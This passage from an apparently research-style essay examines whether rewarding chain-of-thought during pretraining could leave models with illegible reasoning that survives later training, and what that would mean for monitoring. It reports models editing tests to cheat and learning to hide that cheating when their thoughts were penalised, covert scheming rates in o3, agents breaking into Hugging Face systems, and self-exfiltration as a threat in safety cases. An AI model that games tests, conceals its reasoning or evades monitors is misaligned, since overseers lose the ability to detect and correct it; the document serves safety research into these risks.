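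To test whether the illegible text mattered, Jose cut off QwQ's thoughts where they first became illegible and made the model answer straight away. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which Jose also describes as a 36 per cent increase in wrong answers. The two figures agree if the increase is in percentage points and accuracy fell from about 68 to 32 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent that random guessing would give.

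The drop in performance after the cut shows that the model needed something in the rest of the thought, but not necessarily the illegible words. The cut also removed any legible reasoning that came later and kept the model from reasoning further. Cutting legible thoughts at a similar point would have shown how much of the drop came from stopping early.

Jose then had QwQ answer every question 100 times and measured the correlation between an attempt's legibility and its correctness. The average correlation was 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was positive for some questions and negative for others.

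These results are compatible because the experiments make different comparisons. Cutting off a thought compares an illegible continuation with no continuation, while repeated sampling compares illegible and legible attempts at the same question. Suppose a model is right 68 per cent of the time when it finishes its reasoning, in either style, and 32 per cent of the time when it is interrupted. Interrupting an illegible thought would then lower accuracy by 36 percentage points, even though illegible reasoning was no better than legible reasoning.

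On this reading, strange wording is another way of doing the same reasoning, with no special advantage. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model chose its own style in each attempt. If its reasoning tends to become illegible when an attempt is going badly, the difficulty of those attempts could hide a real benefit from the strange wording. A large benefit would probably still have shown up.

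The SPAR experiments and Jose's results could also be two stages of one process. Another commenter on the SPAR project expects a model to start making some use of its gibberish if training goes on long enough, because the gibberish is already there. The SPAR runs were fairly short (the one that produced the babysitting example had 234 updates), while DeepSeek and Alibaba trained their models far more extensively. Nobody in either project followed a single model as it went from ignoring its gibberish to needing it.

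### What should carry over to next-token rewards

The effect of temperature should carry over most directly, because it depends on which tokens the model samples and not on what the reward measures. At 0.7, a well-trained model samples few nonsense tokens for RLP to reinforce. That temperature may be less safe early in pretraining, when a model is less certain about which tokens make sense. If each nonsense token in the earlier illustration were a millionth as likely as the sensible one, instead of a hundred-millionth, the rate of nonsense tokens at 0.7 would rise from 0.04 per million to about 27 per million. Raising the temperature to encourage more varied thoughts would add to the risk.

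RLP's reward has one advantage over simply checking the answer. In the SPAR experiments, nonsense did not reduce the reward as long as the final answer was right. RLP's reward falls whenever a distraction makes the true token even slightly less likely. If some nonsense lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.38, the reward drops by 0.051, whereas RPT's reward stays at 1 if the model still makes the right prediction. RLP should therefore discourage nonsense that disturbs the model a little, though the penalty is small compared with the differences in reward between useful and useless thoughts. It does not discourage nonsense that the model has learned to ignore completely.

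The failure to produce useful compressed reasoning should also carry over, at least for small models, since RLP's own tests with short thoughts gave a similar result. The junk tails are less relevant because they came from a reward for unusual wording, while RLP has no such reward and only leaves out the penalty.

It is harder to know how far Jose's results apply to RLP. Of the 14 models, R1-Zero's training was the most similar to RLP, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. But Jose's illegible passages tended to come late in long thoughts about hard questions. The excerpts he graded were about 5,000 characters each, or very roughly 1,250 tokens, so even the longest thought that RLP allows would be shorter than two excerpts. Short thoughts about ordinary documents would probably stay more legible. A developer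 who allowed much longer thoughts about difficult scientific text would come closer to the conditions in which R1 became hard to read.

None of the papers on RLP, Quiet-STaR and RPT tracks legibility over a long run of reinforcement learning on pretraining text. Viteri and colleagues came closest by measuring how useful Mistral's thoughts on Wikipedia articles were to Llama, but their runs were short and used a KL penalty.

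A developer could fill much of this gap by saving copies of the model during a long run, grading several thousand thoughts from each and giving the same thoughts to another model. Outside researchers could do the grading if the developer released the copies. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes a 32-billion-parameter coding model released in this way, though its mid-training did not reward thoughts. The team published versions from after mid-training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so anyone can compare the model's reasoning before and after each of the last two stages.

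## Whether later training would change the habit

A strange way of reasoning that forms during pretraining matters for oversight only if the finished model still uses it. Between the two come fine-tuning, alignment training and often a great deal of outcome reinforcement learning. When people worry that pretraining would "fix" a style of reasoning, they could mean any of three things:

- The style is present, meaning that the model already uses it when post-training starts.
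- The style is persistent, meaning that the model still uses it after fine-tuning on readable reasoning.
- The style is recurrent, meaning that fine-tuning removes it but later reinforcement learning brings it back.

All three are claims about a comparison. Take two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included RLP, and let I(s) be the share of a model's thoughts that are illegible at stage s. The effect of RLP at that stage is

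$$D(s)=I_{\text{RLP}}(s)-I_{\text{ordinary}}(s)$$

with s = 0 at the start of post-training, s = 1 after fine-tuning and s = 2 after later reinforcement learning. A present style means D(0) > 0 and a persistent one means D(1) > 0. A recurrent one means that D(1) is about zero and D(2) is not. If both models end up equally hard to read, D(2) is zero, and the cause is the later reinforcement learning rather than RLP.

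### What post-training did to RLP's models

Hatamizadeh and colleagues came closest to making this comparison. They gave RLP models and ordinary ones the same post-training. They first fine-tuned the models on 456,024 worked examples from OpenThoughts3, a public reasoning dataset, then used outcome reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems.

That much fine-tuning could well replace whatever style RLP had formed. Fine-tuning sets a target for every token, so even if the examples averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they would contain about 456 million targets. RLP's main run produced only about 10 million scores, one for each thought. Where the two conflict, the fine-tuning examples control wording much more directly.

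RLP's lead in accuracy did survive. After post-training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.51 with RLP and 39.90 with ordinary pretraining on the same text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with post-training, but their own scores show the lead shrinking:

| Model | RLP's lead before post-training | RLP's lead after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |
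| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 18.5 points | 2.8 points |

Correcting the error in the mathematics averages changes the Qwen leads by less than a tenth of a point. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the version without RLP even scored higher in science than the version with it, 66.9 to 64.8, averaged over four sampled answers per question.

Post-training removed half of the difference in accuracy in one case and about 85 per cent in the other. The remaining difference shows that RLP had some lasting effect on the model, but not that this effect extended to how the model writes. A model could stay better at arithmetic while adopting the wording of its new examples. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report no measure of style after post-training, so we can't tell from their results how much, if at all, the style changed.

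Their experiment is even less informative about recurrence. One pass through 7,500 problems in batches of 1,024 takes about seven updates, if the batch size counts problems. The SPAR run that produced foreign words in a babysitting problem had 234 updates. Even if RLP had left a strange style, it would have had little chance to reappear in seven updates.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also call this post-training "alignment", which is misleading because neither stage was meant to teach the model values or how to respond to a harmful request. Actual alignment training doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning easier to read, as OpenAI's o3 shows. Samples of its reasoning from before safety training already contain odd shorthand and words used in new senses. The released model's reasoning is harder to read, with long runs of repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" that are far rarer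 in the earlier samples. The safety training included fine-tuning on reasoning, so training directly on thoughts doesn't guarantee that they become easier to read.

A style might also persist in some settings but not others. RLP's thoughts follow an instruction to continue a document, while the fine-tuning examples are mostly questions with solutions. A model could pick up the new style for questions but go back to the old one when continuing a half-finished report. Testing it only on exam questions would miss this.

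### How reinforcement learning could revive a rare style

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model already writes, so if fine-tuning made a style rare without eliminating it, later rewards could make it common again.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues study a simple version of this problem in theory. Their model has to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Most sequences in its training data are short, but a few work through the problem at length. Suppose a short answer is a guess, right half the time, and a long one is always right. If training keeps only the correct answers and the model learns to imitate them, the odds of a long answer double each round.

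The same arithmetic applies to any two styles. If thoughts in a strange style lead to a correct answer at rate a, and plain ones at rate b, then after k rounds

$$\text{odds}_k=\text{odds}_0\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^k$$

When a is twice b, a style that starts at 1 per cent of thoughts becomes the more common one after seven rounds. If fine-tuning had pushed it down to one thought in a million, it would take 20 rounds. Making the style 10,000 times rarer therefore delays this by only 13 rounds, provided that the model still samples it. In a small run, with 16 attempts at each of 7,500 problems, a one-in-a-million style would probably never appear.

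The strange style's advantage in accuracy matters much more than how common it is at the start. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and the plain style 68 per cent, it takes about 160 rounds to go from 1 per cent to half. If they are equally accurate, this process doesn't bring the strange style back. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found almost no correlation between legibility and correctness, which suggests that many strange styles have little or no advantage. A private code that formed because it helped prediction would be more likely to return than a useless habit, but only if it also helped with the later tasks.

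In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how little pretraining exposure is enough for reinforcement learning to build on. They trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was rare during pretraining and appeared only in problems with two operations. Half of the reinforcement learning then used that setting, in problems with up to 20 operations. The models' skills failed to transfer to the rare setting when it had made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining or less, but transferred even to the hardest problems when it had made up 1 per cent.

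The result concerns the settings of arithmetic problems, which differ from styles of writing, and the 1 per cent threshold is specific to these small models and this task. But it shows that even a slight trace left by pretraining can determine what reinforcement learning later achieves. It also suggests that a trace can be too faint to matter, which would favour very thorough fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour common even if it almost never appears after fine-tuning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought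 out correct moves that had been nearly absent, along with some wrong ones.

Shen and colleagues also found that a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining tended to improve faster too, and the same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. The effects of pretraining therefore persist through later training, but in these experiments the effect was on skill. The chess models reasoned entirely in moves, so they produced no prose whose legibility could change.

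Meta's work on the coding model CWM provides a more direct example. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became less common early in reinforcement learning. Later it sometimes increased because some successful attempts happened to contain it, especially in long software engineering tasks. The gibberish did not come from a predictive-gain reward, and its origin is unknown, but the example shows that reinforcement learning can bring back a habit it had first reduced. A developer who checked legibility only early in reinforcement learning could have concluded that the problem was going away.

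### The dispute over Claude

If reasoning tends to keep the style it starts with, a model fine-tuned on readable thoughts might stay readable through a long period of reinforcement learning. Researchers have argued about this online, mostly using Anthropic's Claude models as the test case because their reasoning is unusually easy to read.

One explanation is the "good init" (good initialisation) hypothesis, which holds that models that start with readable reasoning tend to keep it. Earlier Claude models received rewards that depended partly on their reasoning. According to supporters of the hypothesis, Anthropic stopped doing this with the Claude 4.5 models but first fine-tuned them on reasoning from the earlier ones. If reinforcement learning always made reasoning illegible unless a developer penalised strange text, the 4.5 models' reasoning should have become harder to read than that of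 their predecessors. It doesn't appear to have done so, which supporters attribute to the initial fine-tuning.

Others reply that models' reasoning becomes less readable by default, and that where it stays readable, a developer has probably put pressure on it, deliberately or not. Their main evidence comes from OpenAI's models. For example, OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that 0.55 per cent of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context.

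What Anthropic has disclosed about its training supports part of each account:

| Models | Pressure on their reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Some, partly because of internal miscommunication |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No training on the chain of thought |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Accidental, in about 8 per cent of training episodes |

The forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic's admission that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its thoughts. Anthropic later wrote on its Alignment Science blog that preparing the sabotage risk report had led it to change its training, partly to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card confirming that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought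 (Anthropic, 2025).

The figure for the later models comes from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A technical error had exposed the models' reasoning to the reward function. An earlier, separate error had done the same in far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) summarises a section of Anthropic's August 2026 report as disclosing that the company had exposed reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

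This leaves the Claude 4.5 generation as the only fairly clean test of the good init hypothesis, and even that test has two problems. First, rewards for a model's answers can also affect its thoughts, because the same weights produce both. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that this has shaped Claude's reasoning more than the accidents have, partly because Claude doesn't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes thinks in the answer. Second, outsiders may not be reading the original thoughts. A commenter points out in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* that the system cards for Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 said Anthropic usually shared the full reasoning. The cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer said this, so people may now be judging the legibility of a summary.

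Starting with readable reasoning is not enough to keep it readable under bad conditions. The small models in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* had learned to reason by imitation, but they still picked up nonsense tokens at a high sampling temperature. DeepSeek's R1 seems to be another example. Unlike R1-Zero, it started from fine-tuning on readable reasoning, but it scored only slightly better on Jose's scale, where higher grades mean less legible thoughts. R1 scored 4.30 and R1-Zero scored 4.59.

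Those grades may be unreliable because Jose ran R1 through a service that passes requests to many server operators. Some experienced users of R1 find its reasoning perfectly readable and report that a badly configured server makes it produce a jumble of unrelated words in both its thoughts and its answers. But Jose recalls still finding illegible thoughts after excluding operators that ran a compressed version of the model. Until someone repeats the comparison on a server known to be configured correctly, it is weak evidence of how much a readable start helps.

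The claim that reasoning will drift is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any legible model to pressure that outsiders can't see. Supporters of the good init hypothesis point out that reasoning from Google, xAI and several Chinese developers is also much more readable than o3's. That makes o3 look like an exception, but nobody outside those companies knows how they trained their models.

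If starting points matter most, an illegible style from pretraining would be a bad start, and the natural remedy would be to fine-tune the model thoroughly on readable thoughts before reinforcement learning. If models drift by default, developers need to keep correcting the drift whether or not the model had RLP, and an early reward adds less to the problem. In the notation above, I(2) would then be high for both models and D(2) would be small.

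### When reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier to monitor

Later reinforcement learning doesn't always make models harder to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested an earlier observation that models often become easier to monitor at the start of outcome reinforcement learning, even though the reward doesn't target this. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, for 800 steps on different kinds of tasks.

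In most of their tests they inserted a hint into a question and had another model read the thoughts to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags answers at random can't do better than 0.25, on average.

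The table shows the improvement in this score, averaged over both models and a selection of the tests:

| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early and depended on the training data. Instruction-following tasks, which require an answer to meet stated constraints, helped most at first, and a varied mixture kept helping the longest. Training on science made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor on coding questions.

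The early figures are somewhat inflated because Xiong and colleagues took the best score from the first 300 steps. Even if scores only fluctuated from one saved copy to the next, the best of several would tend to beat the starting score. This is a less likely explanation for the differences between kinds of data, since every row's score was chosen the same way.

The improvement also did not seem to come from the model becoming more capable, since accuracy and monitorability were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied between models and subjects. Training the distilled model on hard problems left it with an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems and 0.36 for a mixture. Raising the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29, though accuracy rose slightly. Frontier developers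 want their models to work on hard problems at length, so their training may improve monitorability less.

The most encouraging evidence that late training could change an old habit comes from Xiong and colleagues, who trained each model for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. Peak monitorability was 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the distilled model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 in 800-step runs without any instruction following. The extra 400 steps could explain some of the difference, but monitorability could evidently still change after the first 600 steps.

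But both models had already learned to write long, readable reasoning before the experiment. It therefore tested whether readable reasoning becomes more informative, and leaves open whether unreadable reasoning would become readable. Monitorability tended to rise as the models' responses became more predictable, probably because, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning to fewer patterns, which are easier to monitor. If the dominant pattern after pretraining were one that people couldn't read, the same narrowing could entrench it.

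As monitorability rose, the models' attention also shifted from their reasoning to the original question when they produced answers. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, since a model might mention a hint in its reasoning without using that reasoning to reach its answer. In a second test, they altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The results mostly agreed with the first test for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the distilled model.

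### How a style can pass from one model to the next

Developers often use an existing model's reasoning as warm-start data, the examples used to fine-tune a new model before reinforcement learning. If the existing model had learned a strange style from RLP, the new model could learn it from these examples, even without any reward during pretraining. The comparison D(s) would not detect this if both of the models it compares were trained on the same examples of that style.

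In discussing the accidents at Anthropic, Redwood Research raises the concern that future models could partly inherit obfuscated thinking. This may already have happened at OpenAI. Some of o3's peculiar words reappear in the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, possibly because OpenAI trained those models on o3's thoughts. It's also possible that all three models share a base model and the words come from it.

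Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI also accidentally exposed reasoning to some graders, the models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability stayed roughly constant over that part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and saw no effect on monitorability.

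This removed about 80 per cent of the reviewer's added concern. The rest is about rare thoughts that an average wouldn't pick up. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, it would mark down 15 attempts in every million. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over a very large run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its monitorability score hardly changed. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something like this at perhaps 3 per cent, and notes that later models trained on this one's outputs could inherit the result.

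A developer can filter warm-start data, and an illegible style should be among the easier things to filter out because a reader can see it. Goals are harder to remove, and Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which goals and values passed from one model to another through reasoning, even after filtering that targeted some of them. A private code that looked like ordinary prose would be similarly hard to filter out.

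Readable warm-start data also has a drawback. A commenter on Redwood's review suggests that fine-tuning on any model's reasoning could teach a new model that its thoughts should look nice, even if it would otherwise have reasoned openly about misbehaving. Fine-tuning might then fix the illegibility left by pretraining but also make the reasoning less candid, and a legibility grade would reflect only the first change.

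### A test of all three claims

No published experiment measures D(s) at all three stages, but one is feasible. At the speed that Hatamizadeh and colleagues report, their main RLP run of about 1,200 updates would take roughly four hours on 32 of NVIDIA's H100 processors. A run ten times as long, which would give a style more time to form, would take less than two days. The experiment could go as follows:

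1. Start from one base model. Train one copy with RLP and another with ordinary next-token prediction on the same text, with enough extra text to match the computing power.
2. Train a third copy in a way that reliably produces strange thoughts, such as sampling at a high temperature.
3. Fine-tune all three copies on the same readable reasoning, saving versions after 10,000, 100,000 and 456,000 examples.
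4. Give all three the same alignment training.
5. Run outcome reinforcement learning for thousands of updates, on varied tasks and without showing the thoughts to any grader.
6. Score the thoughts before step 3, after each stage, and every few hundred updates during step 5.

The experiment includes the third copy because RLP might not produce an illegible style. In that case, comparing only the first two copies couldn't show whether the style persists. A copy with a known bad habit would show whether fine-tuning can remove that kind of habit, and how many examples that takes.

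The graders should not know which copy wrote a thought, and they should see thoughts about both questions and half-finished documents. The ordinary copy can write thoughts at the start too, if the researchers give it the same instruction RLP uses. A second model should also try to make predictions using the thoughts, since a private code could look readable.

To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 1 per cent rate of illegible thoughts from a 2 per cent rate, the researchers would need about 2,300 thoughts from each copy at each stage. They would also need to repeat the whole experiment with several random seeds, because a difference between two single runs could be chance. The possible results are easy to interpret:

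| RLP copy against ordinary copy after fine-tuning | After long reinforcement learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Less legible | Less legible | The style is persistent |
| Equally legible | Less legible | The style is recurrent |
| Less legible | Equally legible | Later training removed the style, or the ordinary copy drifted as far |
| Equally legible | Equally legible, both good | Fine-tuning was enough, if there was a style to remove |
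| Equally legible | Equally legible, both poor | Later reinforcement learning is the cause |

Step 5 is the most expensive step, but shortening it would be a mistake. CWM's gibberish declined before it increased, so an experiment that stopped after a few updates could record a decline and miss a later increase.

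## What illegible pretraining thoughts would mean for monitoring

No experiment has yet shown that a predictive-gain reward gives a model an opaque style of reasoning that survives later training. If it does, the harm would depend on how much developers rely on reading the model's thoughts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR analysed the incident. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who led the analysis, as writing that it would have been much harder without the agents' thoughts.

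### An opportunity that training could close

Korbak and colleagues describe three uses for reading a model's thoughts. A monitor can catch a harmful plan in time to block the action or send it for review. Researchers can notice unwanted goals before the model acts on them. They can also find that a test is flawed because the model has memorised the answers or detected that it is being tested.

They warn that all this may depend on how developers train models today, and they list four changes that could undermine it: far more outcome reinforcement learning, rewards for the thoughts themselves, indirect pressure on thoughts through the answers, and architectures that reason without writing text. The list doesn't include rewards during pretraining. The closest item is the growth of outcome reinforcement learning, which worries them because most earlier training pressure came from text that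 people had written or judged. A predictive-gain reward only partly fits this concern, because people wrote the text that the model has to predict but nobody wrote or judged the thought.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train or release. If a new architecture lacks readable thoughts, they suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with it at all, and the same question makes sense for a new pretraining reward. But they think a developer might be right to use a method that greatly improved alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability.

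Parts of the industry have taken up this advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends making monitorability a key metric in development decisions (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assesses the monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before training with them. Bensinger reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) that OpenAI paused some model development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor the models.

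Outsiders can rarely check such decisions. According to Infobae, The Information reported that OpenAI had developed GPT-6 Astra partly with a technique that hides the model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused but gave no details, so the public can't tell which training choices made Astra harder to monitor.

### Why a rule against grading thoughts doesn't help

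The best-known rule for keeping thoughts monitorable is not to let their content affect the reward. Much of the case for this rule comes from an experiment by Baker and colleagues. They gave a model programming tasks and told it not to edit the tests, but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they undid the model's changes to the tests. Under ordinary outcome reinforcement learning, the model cheated more and more and was open about it. A monitor that read only the thoughts caught nearly every case.

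The researchers then penalised the model when the monitor found signs of cheating in its thoughts. A little of this training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With more training, the model learned to conceal its cheating, as described earlier. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as slightly weaker or more expensive models, to avoid putting strong training pressure on the models' thoughts.

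RLP fully follows the rule, which removes that reason for concealment. But the rule only prevents pressure on the content of thoughts. It doesn't create pressure to keep them readable, and neither does a predictive-gain reward.

The same gap would affect automated checks. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI built a system that scans training runs for cases where thoughts accidentally influenced the reward. In RLP, the only grader is the model itself, which has to read each thought to make its prediction. Such a scan would flag either every thought or none, depending on how a developer defined a grader, and neither result would show whether the wording was becoming harder to read.

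The two kinds of failure can also differ in how easy they are to notice. The penalised model wrote fluent thoughts with the important part missing, which a reader could easily have taken at face value. If RLP produced gibberish, anyone who opened a transcript would see it, and the developer would at least know that the evidence was gone. They would not have that warning if RLP produced a private code made of ordinary words.

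### Which rewards break monitorability

In 2026, safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before any training, whether a reward will make thoughts less transparent. They split the total reward into two parts:

$$R=R_{\text{output}}(y)+R_{\text{CoT}}(c)$$

The first part depends only on the final output y, such as whether code passes its tests. The second depends only on the text of the thought c. The output reward determines what the model has to work out, while the thought reward determines what it may write down. The pair falls into one of three categories:

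- In conflict: a thought that scores well cannot describe the computation that the output reward calls for. A penalty for mentioning cheating, combined with tests that the model can pass only by cheating, is one example.
- Orthogonal: at least one thought both scores well and describes the computation accurately. If the model has to write in capital letters, it can still announce in capitals that it will cheat.
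- Aligned: writing a thought that scores well makes the model do computations that improve its output. Rewards for sound reasoning steps can work this way.

The researchers tested these categories on two tasks. In one, the model had to put a backdoor into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the state of the coin. Some runs used full reinforcement learning, and others used an in-context version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. For example, a length penalty on the coin task led to abbreviations too short for a reader to understand. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which suggests that the models start with a strong tendency to reason openly.

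Under this scheme, a predictive-gain reward is an output reward with no accompanying thought reward. Every thought, including one that accurately describes the computation, gets a thought reward of zero, so the two rewards are orthogonal and monitorability should stay high. Because RLP never samples an output, its score could also be treated as a function of the thought alone, but then the whole reward would be a single term with nothing to conflict with. A developer could still create a conflict by adding a length limit too short for the reasoning the prediction needs.

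This counts in RLP's favour, but the framework assumes that the model's thoughts are transparent when training starts. That assumption is reasonable late in pretraining but less so early on, when the model's tendency to reason in plain language is still weak. The DeepMind tests began with models that already had this tendency, so they can't show what happens when a reward helps to create it.

### No readable version to compare with

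Developers often judge a model's thoughts by comparing them with those of an earlier version. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) if monitorability falls during training. If an illegible style formed during pretraining, the last readable checkpoint would predate all post-training. Going back to it would mean repeating the fine-tuning, alignment training and reinforcement learning, and perhaps much of the pretraining too if rewards were introduced early in pretraining.

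Comparisons could also give false comfort. OpenAI's reassurance about its accidental grading of thoughts rested partly on a steady monitorability score, but a steady score is reassuring only if it starts high. A score that stayed at 0.3 throughout post-training would be just as steady.

A KL penalty could even protect the opaque style. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, counts this penalty among the forces that limit drift, because it holds a model close to its behaviour before reinforcement learning. The model then maximises

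$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.1, that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and that the reference model writes plain thoughts only 1 per cent of the time. A model that switched entirely to plain thoughts would then pay at least 0.1 × ln(1/0.01) ≈ 0.46, nearly half the value of a correct answer. If the reference model wrote plainly 99 per cent of the time, the same change would cost as little as 0.001.

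The missing baseline may matter less for the reasoning that developers most want to monitor. RLP's thoughts concern only the next token of a document and can be very short. An agent that spends hours on a programming task has to plan, read files, run programs and recover from errors. A base model has hardly done any of this, so it has little agentic reasoning for RLP to make illegible. A developer could use the first fine-tuned version of the agent as the baseline if its thoughts were readable.

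How much this helps depends on how closely the style is tied to continuing documents. RLP improved scores on mathematics and science questions that call for worked solutions, so its effects on ability spread beyond thoughts written to predict the next token. The wording of those thoughts might spread too. A developer would need to read thoughts from long agentic tasks to find out.

### Alignment training without a view of the reasoning

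Developers use a model's thoughts to judge whether alignment training has worked for the right reasons. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

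The models may have become more honest, or they may have got better at recognising tests. To explain o3's whole improvement by recognition alone, suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise acts covertly as often as before. It would then have to recognise

$$1-\frac{0.4}{13}\approx 97\%$$

of the tests. With readable thoughts, researchers can count how often the model mentions being in a test and compare the count with this figure. With opaque thoughts, they would have the same drop in covert actions and much less idea of what caused it. OpenAI acknowledges that its results "rely on our ability to read and trust the models' reasoning".

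This kind of alignment training also teaches a model what to write in its thoughts. A model with an opaque style might learn to discuss the rules in good English and then do the rest of its reasoning in its old style, and the readable part would make the training look successful. This is speculation, but it is a reason to check whether the readable part influences what the model does.

Illegible thoughts would also make it harder to decide whether to continue or change a training run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to make this decision. Developers could still look for signs in the model's actions. But if a model considered a bad action and decided against it, the only sign would be in its thoughts, and this is the sort of early warning a developer would most want.

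Another model might be able to read what people can't. Schulz proposes a separate translator that turns illegible thoughts into plain text. It would run only when someone needed to monitor the model and would stay outside the main training process, so the reasoning model would not learn to tailor its thoughts to the translator. The results already described are mixed. Other models could use the thoughts in Viteri and colleagues' experiments but had more trouble with those of Sullivan and Koller's drifted models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) leaves open, for future work, whether AI monitors can understand thoughts that people can't.

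The main difficulty is to know whether a translation is right. A translator could produce a sensible explanation that has little to do with the original, and Schulz lists this as an open problem. A predictive-gain reward does at least suggest a test. Replace the thought c with its translation T(c), and measure how much of the gain remains:

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},T(c))-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

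In the earlier example, "sun sun plnt lite" raised the probability of "sunlight" from 0.10 to 0.45. If a translator renders it as "plants get their energy from the sun" and this raises the probability to 0.40, retention is 1.386/1.504, or about 92 per cent. A high score over many passages would suggest that the translations keep most of what the model uses, but it would not prove that they are faithful, because a capable translator could predict the next word itself and include it in the translation. The missing 8 per cent could also contain the part that matters for monitoring.

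If only an AI system can read the thoughts, people also have to trust that system. Schulz notes that a safety argument that relies on deference to an AI's judgement is harder to make than one that people can check.

### Safety arguments with less evidence

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument that its AI system is very unlikely to do catastrophic harm. Schulz builds one from two claims. The first is that the model can't do a particular dangerous thing, such as copying itself out of a company's servers, without using its thoughts to keep track of the steps. The second is that a monitor would catch the model if it reasoned about doing this. The argument requires only that the model can't do the dangerous part of its reasoning unseen.

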